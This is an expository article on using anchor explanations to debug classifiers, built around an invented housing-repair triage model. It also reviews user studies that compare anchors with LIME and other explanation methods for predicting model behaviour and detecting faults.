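Comparing anchors at two precision thresholds also helps show how stable the rules are. *Machine learning prediction of depression in culturally diverse families* does this at 90% and 95% for a model based on a Korean health survey. A condition that appears at both thresholds and with every seed is a better lead than one that appears in only some runs.

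A very high threshold can make the rules unreadable. *Explainability in action*, an evaluation of explanations for medical data, reports the effect of raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99. The average number of conditions rose from 2.4 to 3.7 for a model concerned with caesarean sections, and from 11 to 17 for one concerned with diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Few people could judge whether a combination of 17 conditions is reasonable.

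### Look for conditions that don't belong or are missing

Four of the housing association's anchors illustrate what to look for.

| Message | Model's label | Anchor | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water pouring through the ceiling | urgent | "water", "pouring" | none |
| Smell of gas near the meter, photo attached | routine | "photo", "attached" | irrelevant conditions |
| No heating and we have a baby | urgent | "baby" | missing condition |
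| Small crack in a bathroom tile | routine | "small" | rule too broad |

The second label is wrong, and the anchor suggests that the mention of a photo caused the error. Tenants in an emergency rarely stop to take a photo, so most messages with photos in the training data were routine. The third label is right, but "baby" is enough to produce it without "no heating", so the model would probably also label a request to fit a baby gate as urgent. "Small" is a fair sign of a routine job, but the rule would also apply to a message about a small fire.

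The 2018 anchors paper gives a serious example of an anchor with conditions that don't belong. For a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, one anchor for "rearrested" was "male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married, and crime not against property". Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions, because race and sex feature prominently.

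The anchor is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show how much race contributes. "Crime not against property" also appears in an anchor for the opposite prediction, together with "no priors" and "no prison violations", so a condition's presence in an anchor doesn't show whether it makes the prediction more or less likely. One check is to remove race from the rule and estimate the precision again. If it falls from 0.96 to 0.80, for instance, the model gives a different label to many people who meet the other four conditions but aren't black. If it hardly changes, the search may have added race unnecessarily, or the data may contain too few people of other races to affect the average. A more direct test is to change only the race in each record and count how many labels change.

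An anchor revealed a fault in a system that answers questions about pictures because it lacked a condition that should have been there. The picture showed a dog, and the system correctly answered "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?" The anchor was the single word "What", without "animal". The system also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?" and "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

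But the fault is narrower than the anchor suggests. When asked "What color is the wall?" about the same picture, the system answered "white". The perturbation distribution D could not have produced this question, because D only produces questions as long as the original, which is two words longer. The anchor is therefore evidence that the system answers "dog" to most questions built like the original, but it is not evidence that the system does so for every question starting with "What".

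### Read the altered inputs and the exceptions

The toenail question, found by reading the altered inputs, is more revealing than the rule "What". Ribeiro and colleagues also examined altered inputs for Inception-V3, an image classifier that had recognised a beagle. The anchor consisted of parts of the dog. The model still gave the label "beagle", with over 90% confidence, to some altered images that showed the dog underwater, in the sky, without legs or with a human body.

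Whether this is a fault depends on the list of expectations. A beagle underwater is still a beagle, so a breed classifier should ignore the water. Accepting a human body would be a problem for a system that counts the dogs in a park. The altered images are collages, so developers should confirm the behaviour with real photographs, such as ones of swimming dogs.

The housing association's staff read altered versions of the gas message that keep "photo" and "attached". The model labels 970 of the 1,000 versions "routine", including 475 of the 500 that still contain "gas". So "gas" has some effect, because the model labels 5% of the versions with it "urgent", compared with 1% of the rest. But the mention of a photo nearly always outweighs it, which contradicts the staff's list.

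Some exceptions come from altered inputs that make no sense, and it helps to set these aside. Pasquato and colleagues had a similar problem because they trained their black hole model on simulated star clusters, and some real clusters didn't resemble the simulations. They scored each cluster on how closely it resembled the training data, and flagged real clusters that scored below the bottom tenth of the simulated test clusters. Developers could score altered inputs the same way, at least for data with few features, where such scores work well.

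### Test the suspicious rule on new inputs

So far, the staff know only how the model treats altered messages. To confirm that "photo attached" has at least 95% precision on real messages, they need 59 matches with no exceptions. If 2% of messages match, that takes about 2,950 messages on average, or three weeks of requests. The number of matches varies, so the staff should plan for about 3,600 messages to be 95% sure of getting 59 matches. A program can pick out the matches, so the model needs to label only those.

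A test that allows no exceptions will often fail a good rule. For example, a rule with a true precision of 99% has a 45% chance of producing at least one exception in 59 inputs. A larger sample can allow a few exceptions while keeping the same 5% limit on wrongly passing a rule, provided that the staff choose the sample size and the number of allowed exceptions in advance.

| Exceptions allowed | Matching inputs needed | Real inputs at 2% coverage | Chance that a rule with 99% precision passes |
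|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 2,950 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 4,650 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 6,200 | 87% |

The basic test needs more cases when an anchor's coverage is low. In *Explainability in action*, anchors at a threshold of 0.95 covered 22% of cases on average for breast cancer and 1% for diabetic retinopathy. At those rates, the test would need about 270 patients for a breast cancer rule and 5,900 for a retinopathy rule.

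Suppose the model labels all 59 messages "routine". The rule passes, but the staff still have to read the messages to find out whether the labels are right. They find four that should have been labeled "urgent".

The 59 messages also don't show that the mention of a photo caused the labels, because most of them do describe minor jobs. To isolate the phrase's effect, the staff take 100 messages that the model labels "urgent" and add "Photo attached" to each. The model then labels 62 of them "routine". Adding "Thank you" instead changes only three labels. This test also takes less work, because it can use any urgent message.

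*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) describes three tests for a suspected shortcut in models that predict the outcomes of UK employment tribunal cases. The researchers suspected that certain phrases gave the outcome away. First, they trained a simple model on only 200 of these phrases, to see whether they were enough to predict the outcome. Second, they removed the phrases from the test documents and reran the original model, to measure how much it relied on them. Third, they retrained the model without the phrases, to see whether it could still perform well. The housing association would learn most from retraining, because it needs a model that works without the shortcut.

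### Repair the system and repeat

The quickest repair is to delete "photo attached" from each message before the model reads it. The staff try this on the four urgent messages that the model missed. The model now labels two of them urgent, but it still labels the other two routine because they also contain "small".

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains why this happens. Removing a set of conditions that was sufficient for a failure may not prevent the failure, because other conditions may also be sufficient. The paper therefore looks for necessary conditions, whose removal does prevent the failure, and applies the idea to a simulated car with a neural network trained to avoid collisions. An anchor is a sufficient condition, so it can help developers locate a problem but may not show them what to change.

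A better fix is for the housing association to add urgent messages that mention photos, and messages about small but dangerous problems, to the training data. After retraining, the staff repeat the "Photo attached" test on 100 new messages, since the model could have memorised the old ones. They also check overall accuracy and compute new anchors, because the model could have learned another bad rule from the new training data.

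*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that an explanation is useful for debugging only if evidence could prove it wrong, and that many explanations based on inputs are not testable claims about a model's internal mechanisms. An anchor passes part of this test because it predicts the model's label for every input that fits the rule, and anyone with access to the model can count the exceptions. But it doesn't describe what happens inside the model, so it doesn't show developers which part to repair.

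### What a clean result leaves open

The model could still have serious faults even if all 80 anchors look sensible, because it may use a feature that none of them name. The Alan Turing Institute suggests that rules such as "at least three years' experience and a relevant degree", with an 89% chance of "hire", would let people audit hiring decisions for fairness. That precision is below the usual threshold, but even a rule with 100% precision can hide discrimination.

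Suppose a hiring model gives 3 points for experience, 2 for a degree and 1 for being a man, and it accepts anyone with at least 4 points. Every applicant with experience and a degree has at least 5, so "experience and a degree" is an anchor with no exceptions, and sex isn't part of it. But among experienced applicants without a degree, the model accepts every man and rejects every woman.

An auditor who explains the prediction for an experienced man without a degree may still miss this. Suppose half of the altered applicants have a degree and only 5% are women, and the two features are independent. The rule "experience" then fails only for women without a degree, who make up 2.5%. Its precision is 97.5%, so it is an anchor, and the search can stop without adding "male". With equal numbers of men and women, the precision would be 75%, and the search would have to add a condition. An auditor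 should therefore compute anchors on a balanced D as well as on the original one.

A model can also use a stand-in for a feature. If the employer deletes sex from the data, the model may learn to use gaps in employment, which are more common among women. An anchor with the condition "no gap in employment" looks like an ordinary job requirement. The auditor can check whether it is a stand-in for sex by comparing the share of women among applicants who meet the condition with the share among those who don't.

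Rare triggers are much harder to find. Suppose "boiler" and "alarm" together are an anchor for "urgent", but the model switches to "routine" whenever the message contains the abbreviation "CO", for carbon monoxide. If one matching message in a thousand contains it, the anchor's precision is 99.9%. A test on 59 matching messages has a 5.7% chance of including at least one with the trigger. For a 95% chance, the staff would need 2,995 matching messages. At 2% coverage, that is about 150,000 requests, or nearly three years' worth. An attacker who plants a trigger can make it far rarer.

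The fault may also lie outside all the anchors examined. If it affects 1% of messages, the 20 random messages have an 18% chance of including an affected message. Raising that chance to 95% would take 299 random messages. Choosing anchors for their combined coverage helps, but the ten best anchors for the rearrest model covered only about half of the test set.

An outside auditor also doesn't know which model is answering the queries. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that a provider can answer the explanation method's queries with a fairer model than the one it uses for real decisions. The paper advises either inspecting the model's weights or accepting that an audit based on queries can't certify fairness.

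You can check how far to trust a clean result by planting a fault and seeing whether the procedure finds it. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) tested a different explanation method this way. The researchers added coughs to the training recordings of a model that recognises emotions in speech, so that it learned to rely on them. The explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The housing association could train a copy of its model on data in which a harmless word always goes with the label "routine". If the anchors for the copy don't include that word, sensible anchors for the real model are weak evidence that it has no such fault.

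### Published cases

It is hard to find well-documented cases in which an anchor led developers to a confirmed fault and then to a repair. The examples in the 2018 paper end with a suspicious rule, before any fault is confirmed or repaired, and more recent papers tend to present anchors as a way to make a model easier to understand.

*Predicting diabetic peripheral neuropathy through advanced plantar pressure analysis* reports an anchor that should be checked further. The model predicts nerve damage in people with diabetes, and the anchor has a single condition, "vpt right > 0.71", with a precision of 1.0. VPT normally stands for vibration perception threshold, which is how strong a vibration must be before the patient feels it. Doctors measure it to diagnose the same nerve damage. If these measurements helped determine the diagnoses in the data, the model may mostly be repeating those diagnoses.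 A legitimate strong predictor could produce the same anchor, so the next step is to find out how the doctors made the diagnoses.

The paper says a precision of 1.0 means the rule "flawlessly predicts the desired result". This is a misreading, because precision measures agreement with the model, not with the diagnosis.

Such leaks can make a medical model look much better than it is. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) reviewed studies of kidney disease models and found that reported accuracy rose with the severity of the leakage. Features correlated with the diagnostic criteria improved every model tested and raised AdaBoost's accuracy by 5%.

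*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Ovarian Cancer* reports anchors with 100% precision and about 2.5% coverage, and suggests that they could help doctors "rule in" the disease in some groups of patients. Confirming that such a rule matches the model's predictions even 95% of the time would take about 2,360 patients, and using the rules for diagnosis would also require evidence that the model is right about the patients they cover. The paper treats agreement between anchors, LIME and SHAP as a reason to trust the model more. But all three methods describe the same model, so they would probably also agree if it relied on a leak. The paper does advise readers to treat the explanations as associations, not causes.

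In astronomy, Pasquato and colleagues found many of their long anchors hard to interpret, partly because the cutoffs varied widely. They also trained a simple model made only of rules, which they could compare with physics. One condition in the model is that a cluster's core must be large relative to the whole cluster. This makes sense because a black hole in a close pair heats the core and makes it expand. The simple model performed somewhat worse than the boosted trees, but the researchers could check all of it.

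Software engineers have a similar problem with models that sort issue reports into bugs and other requests. In data that Tung and colleagues adapted from an earlier study, reviewers used explanations from LIME and similar methods and judged that 45 of 2,232 correct predictions rested on unrelated or ambiguous words. Tung and colleagues built a tool, TOKI, to automate this review. It groups influential words by meaning and treats the groups close in meaning to the predicted class's name as related. It flags a prediction if the unrelated words have more total influence than the related ones.

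The same approach could screen the words in anchors, but related words can also be a problem. The name of an ethnic group may be close in meaning to "hate speech", and a model that labels every post containing that name as hateful has a serious fault.

Engineers working on control systems often need to know what would have prevented a failure, which an anchor doesn't show. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) describes a search for the smallest changes to a system's input signals and their timing that would have prevented a simulated failure. Developers can use these explanations directly when planning a repair.

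### The testing methods that followed

In 2018, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin also published a method for finding faults in text models directly. Its "semantically equivalent adversarial rules" describe changes that should leave the label the same but don't, whereas an anchor comes from changes that do leave it the same.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) summarises the method. For each text that the model labels correctly, a program generates paraphrases until the label changes or the meaning drifts too far. It turns the paraphrases that changed the label into general rules, such as replacing "what" with "which" before a noun. It discards rules that change the meaning and selects a set that affects many texts with little repetition. A person then decides which rules reveal bugs. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), the generated rules succeeded more often than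 rules written by experts.

CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu, Guestrin and Singh published in 2020, starts from a list of expectations instead of an explanation. Users choose an ability that the model should have, such as handling negation, and write templates that generate many test sentences. Some tests have a known answer. For example, the model should label "The food is not good" as negative. Invariance tests make a change that shouldn't affect the label, such as using a different name. The housing association's "Photo attached" test is one of these. Directional tests make a change that should move the output in a certain direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "and I can smell gas" should never make a repair request less urgent.

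People run out of ideas for good tests when they write them by hand. In 2022, Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg published AdaTest, in which a language model generates new tests similar to those that have already exposed failures. A person keeps the valid ones, and the language model uses them to generate more. Developers then train the model being tested on the failures and repeat the process, because fixing some failures can cause others.

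These methods find faults more directly than anchors do, but someone must first think of what to test. The housing association's staff had listed politeness, spelling and names as things that shouldn't matter, but they hadn't thought of photos until they saw the anchor.

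## Whether anchors help people predict and debug models

The housing association is an invented example. Experiments with real people have mostly tested whether people who have seen an anchor can predict the model's output for new inputs, which is easier to score than whether they can find faults. Someone can predict outputs well and still miss a fault, for example by assuming that a lender has a good reason for refusing everyone from one postcode.

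### Human precision

Ribeiro and colleagues score people's predictions by human precision, which counts only the inputs where a person is confident of knowing what the model will do:

$$\text{human precision} = \frac{\text{correct confident predictions}}{\text{all confident predictions}}$$

Suppose someone sees 20 new inputs, predicts the model's output for eight of them and answers "I don't know" for the other 12. If seven of the eight predictions are right, human precision is 87.5%. Perceived coverage is the share of inputs for which the person made a prediction, here 40%.

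Human precision can be much lower than the rule's own precision, because people may apply the rule to inputs it doesn't cover. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that people who often wrongly think they know what a model will do can hardly claim to understand it.

### The 2018 user study

All 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. They worked on the income and rearrest data, then on two pictures and a system that answers questions about them. To keep the task manageable, the researchers restricted the system to its five most common answers.

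For the income and rearrest data, participants looked at ten predictions without explanations, then at one explanation, then at two. After each stage, they predicted the model's output for ten random test cases. Each participant saw LIME for one dataset and anchors for the other. For each picture, participants answered 20 questions before seeing an explanation and 20 after. They were told to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". LIME's explanations had at most five terms, and the anchors had one to five conditions.

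Without explanations, human precision was 54.8% on income, 83.1% on rearrest, and 61.5% and 68.4% on the two pictures. The table shows the results with explanations.

| Task and number of explanations | Precision, LIME | Precision, anchors | Answered, LIME | Answered, anchors | Time per prediction, LIME | Time per prediction, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 28.5 s | 13.0 s |
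| Income, two | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% | 37.8 s | 10.5 s |
| Rearrest, one | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 24.6 s | 14.4 s |
| Rearrest, two | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% | 24.4 s | 19.2 s |
| First picture, one | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% | 8.6 s | 5.4 s |
| Second picture, one | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% | 11.1 s | 3.7 s |

After one explanation, human precision was between 93.0% and 100% with anchors and between 57.5% and 98.1% with LIME. On the first picture, people with LIME did slightly worse than people with no explanation. Participants were faster with anchors on every task, perhaps partly because they could quickly see that a rule didn't apply and choose "I don't know". In a poll, 21 of the 26 participants preferred anchors, and 24 expected to be more precise with them. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME but also did better with anchors.

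Two results don't favour anchors. On the rearrest data, LIME matched anchors after one explanation, and its users answered more than twice as many questions. On the income data, a second anchor reduced human precision from 100% to 87.4%, slightly below LIME's 89.9%. Out of every hundred questions, participants answered 19 more after the second anchor and got about eight wrong, up from none. They may have become too willing to answer, but each round used new questions, so the second set may have been harder.

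### Fewer wrong answers, but few extra right ones

Human precision leaves out the questions that people decline to answer. Multiplying it by the share answered gives the approximate number of right answers per 100 questions, and the rest of the answered questions are wrong. Each cell below gives the right answers, then the wrong ones.

| Task and number of explanations | No explanation | LIME | Anchors |
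|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 44 / 36 | 61 / 28 | 43 / 0 |
| Income, two | 44 / 36 | 71 / 8 | 54 / 8 |
| Rearrest, one | 53 / 11 | 54 / 1 | 24 / 1 |
| Rearrest, two | 53 / 11 | 46 / 17 | 43 / 2 |
| First picture, one | 24 / 15 | 41 / 30 | 30 / 2 |
| Second picture, one | 21 / 10 | 41 / 13 | 27 / 0 |

People shown LIME explanations gave more right answers than people shown anchors in all six comparisons. Anchors mainly led people to say "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer. On the income data, people shown one anchor gave 36 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but no more right ones.

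Which explanation is better therefore depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, anchors score higher in three of the six comparisons and LIME scores higher in the other three. If a wrong answer loses two points, anchors score higher in four. Anchors suit an engineer who can query the model when unsure, because that engineer loses little by saying "I don't know". They are less useful to someone who has to predict every case.

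The sample was too small to answer finer questions. Each method had about 13 people per dataset, with ten questions per round, and the 97.8% precision for anchors on the rearrest data comes from about 32 answers. LIME's precision on the same data fell from 98.1% to 72.9% after a second explanation. A drop that large suggests the results depended heavily on which explanations and questions people happened to see.

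It is also unclear how closely participants kept to the rules. In the simulated-user experiment, the average anchor for the income data covered about 10% of test rows, but people who had seen one anchor answered 43% of the questions. Either they saw unusually broad anchors or they answered many questions that their anchor didn't cover.

The participants knew what a classifier was and had studied ideas such as cross-validation. A loan applicant or a judge might be more likely to mistake a sufficient condition for a necessary one.

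### Hase and Bansal's stricter test

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations improve simulatability, or how well people can predict a model's output. They compared anchors, LIME and three other methods, using neural networks trained on film reviews and on the income data. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses.

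Hase and Bansal used two kinds of test. In forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. Next, they studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again. They couldn't look back at the examples while predicting. In counterfactual simulation, participants saw an input, its true label and the model's prediction, then predicted the model's output for an edited version of that input. They did this once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with one.

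Unlike the 2018 study, Hase and Bansal's required an answer to every question. They also balanced the inputs so that the model was right on half of them, so people couldn't succeed by guessing the true label. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Its last two rows group the same responses by type of test instead of by dataset. Prototype explanations show the stored example most similar to the input.

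| Responses | Accuracy before | Anchors | LIME | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +3.7 ± 9.7 |
| Income | 70.7% | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Forward simulation | 69.7% | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 63.1% | +5.7 ± 7.9 | +5.3 ± 10.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |

None of the changes for anchors was statistically significant. The study found only two significant results, one for LIME on the income data and one for prototypes in counterfactual simulation. It made 20 comparisons (five methods across four groupings), so we would expect about one significant result even if no explanation helped.

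The study's intervals are too wide to conclude that anchors are useless or that LIME is better. On the income data, the interval for anchors runs from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 13.6. LIME leads anchors by 6.2 points, with a margin of error of roughly 12. Hase and Bansal advise caution for the same reason.

### Why the result was weaker

Requiring an answer to every question removes the main advantage that anchors had in 2018. Suppose people predict a model's output correctly 70% of the time without help, and an anchor that covers 10% of inputs raises this to 95% on those inputs. Their overall accuracy rises by only 2.5 points, far too little for this study to detect. Sixteen anchors that together covered half of the inputs could raise it by 12.5 points, but participants would have to remember them all, and some said it was hard to retain what they had learned.

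Hase and Bansal also didn't use a procedure like submodular pick, which chooses examples for their combined coverage. They note that anchors and LIME might do better in forward simulation with one.

Counterfactual simulation is difficult for a different reason: an anchor is a sufficient condition for a label, but predicting the label after an edit can require a necessary one. In one question, the model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". The edited version began "A teary film", so the anchor no longer applied and gave no information about the new label, which was negative. None of the methods improved accuracy on this question, and only seven of 13 responses were correct after people had seen explanations.

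The two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest. In the 2018 study, one anchor hardly increased the number of right answers on the income data and reduced it on the rearrest data. A test that counts right answers over all inputs should therefore find a small effect.

Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Anchors averaged 3.9 for film reviews and 5.0 for income, compared with 4.8 and 5.4 for LIME. They found no evidence that people who rated an explanation higher predicted the model better. The 2018 poll, in which most participants preferred anchors, is therefore weak evidence without the measured results.

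### Later studies with people

There seems to be no direct replication of the 2018 study, but two experiments from 2025 included anchors.

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of displaying explanations. The 438 participants were mostly not experts, and each saw one type of display for seven loan scenarios. The model was more likely to recommend loans to men. In one scenario, a man and a woman were identical in every other feature, but only one of them got the loan.

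| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP, waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP, force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5, table of feature scores | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris paribus, effect of changing one feature | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Anchors had the lowest comprehension score and the second-lowest score for perceived bias. The comprehension score partly reflects the choice of questions. Participants had to say whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features pushed towards each outcome. An anchor doesn't rank its conditions or show the features that push towards the opposite outcome, so participants couldn't use it to answer the last two questions. Kaufman and colleagues also gave all six displays the same order of feature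 importance, taken from SHAP, so the anchors differed from those the standard search would have produced.

The bias result is more worrying, because the model was unfair and people with anchors noticed this less than people with four of the other displays. But nobody in the study saw anchors for a fair model, so we can't tell whether the other displays helped people detect bias or just made them more suspicious. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the model was biased just because they saw sex listed as a feature.

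In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people accept or reject loan applications. Participants got either no help, the model's prediction alone, or the prediction with one of four types of explanation. One type was an anchor with a threshold of 0.95, shown with its precision and coverage. In the main test, accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions.

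Cau and Spano measured whether people made the right loan decisions, not whether they could predict the model's output. The model was wrong on three of the eight applications in the main session, and an anchor for a wrong prediction can have a precision of 0.99. Someone who took that precision as evidence that the prediction was correct would make worse decisions with the anchor than without it. In written feedback, 12 participants described the rules as useful and easy to understand, and another 12 found them hard to understand or complained that they came without reasons.

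### Language models in place of participants

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask a language model to predict the output of the model being explained. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) scores explanations by how much they improve the accuracy of these predictions, and cites earlier evidence that such scores correlate with how useful people judge the explanations to be.

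Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a serious problem with this approach. Their language models often appeared to ignore the explanations and do the original task themselves. Given only a task description and the class names, the language models matched the explained model's output more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The study tested LIME, concept-based explanations and written reasons, but not anchors.

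The inputs were balanced so that the explained model was wrong on half of them, so always predicting the true label would score 50%. The language model reached 70% without seeing any explanations or examples, which means it reproduced at least 40% of the explained model's mistakes. Adding explanations usually made only a small difference.

Replacing class names such as "positive" with "Class 1" is meant to prevent this, but it creates another shortcut. Poché and colleagues tested a dummy explanation that only named the real class, and it beat every genuine concept-based method. Anchors would probably have the same problem. A language model could infer from the rule "if 'not' and 'bad' are present, predict Class 1" that Class 1 means "positive", then label the other reviews without using the rule again. A fair test of anchors would have to include such a dummy explanation.

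Recent work has also turned to language models' explanations of their own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a two-phase test modelled on Hase and Bansal's, with both human participants and language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares these explanations with feature scores put into words. Neither paper addresses whether a precise rule helps people know when to answer.

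### Trials of explanations for debugging

No published controlled trial appears to have tested whether anchors help people find faults in a model. The closest evidence comes from trials of other explanation methods.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether feature attributions revealed faults planted in image classifiers. A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction, usually as a heat map. The methods tested included LIME and SHAP, but not anchors.

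To create one fault, the researchers placed every bird in the training images against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting model was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. The heat maps highlighted the backgrounds, but they were much less useful for finding mislabelled training images, because the heat map for an image looked similar whether its label was right or wrong.

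In a separate study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and heat maps from one of three methods. They then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
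|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Learned the backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With Integrated Gradients, the median rating was the same for the sound model and the one that had learned the backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the second model's heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. People can therefore see evidence of a fault in an explanation and still not act on it.

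These testers had a visible background to notice, but in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied users who don't know in advance which misleading signal to look for. They tested feature attributions, concept activation (which measures a model's sensitivity to a human-chosen concept) and rankings of the most influential training examples. All three were ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also raised false alarms about models that didn't use the misleading signal.

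*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic view. It proposes a way to score how well any explanation method detects unknown misleading signals, and according to its subtitle, some methods "may be effective". But a good score doesn't guarantee that people will notice the signal, as the quality testers showed.

None of these results applies directly to anchors. A short rule such as "photo, attached" may be easier to question than a heat map, but nobody seems to have tested this. Some of the same difficulties probably apply. The conditions of an image anchor are patches of the picture, so blur can't be a condition, although the anchor could include blurred patches. Anchors can also raise false alarms, because the search sometimes returns a word that the model ignores.

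*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that it is hard to measure how useful explanations are for debugging, and that results from existing tests may not transfer to real settings. It calls for a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models. Researchers could then give some participants anchors, others LIME explanations, and others only the altered inputs with the model's labels. The third group is needed because people can sometimes find a fault by reading altered inputs, without seeing an anchor or a LIME explanation. The collection should also include sound models so that researchers can count false alarms.

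Such a trial would need more people than the studies so far have had. If 40% of participants found a fault without anchors and 60% found it with them, it would need about 97 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 2018 study had 26 participants in total, and Kaufman and colleagues had about 73 per display.
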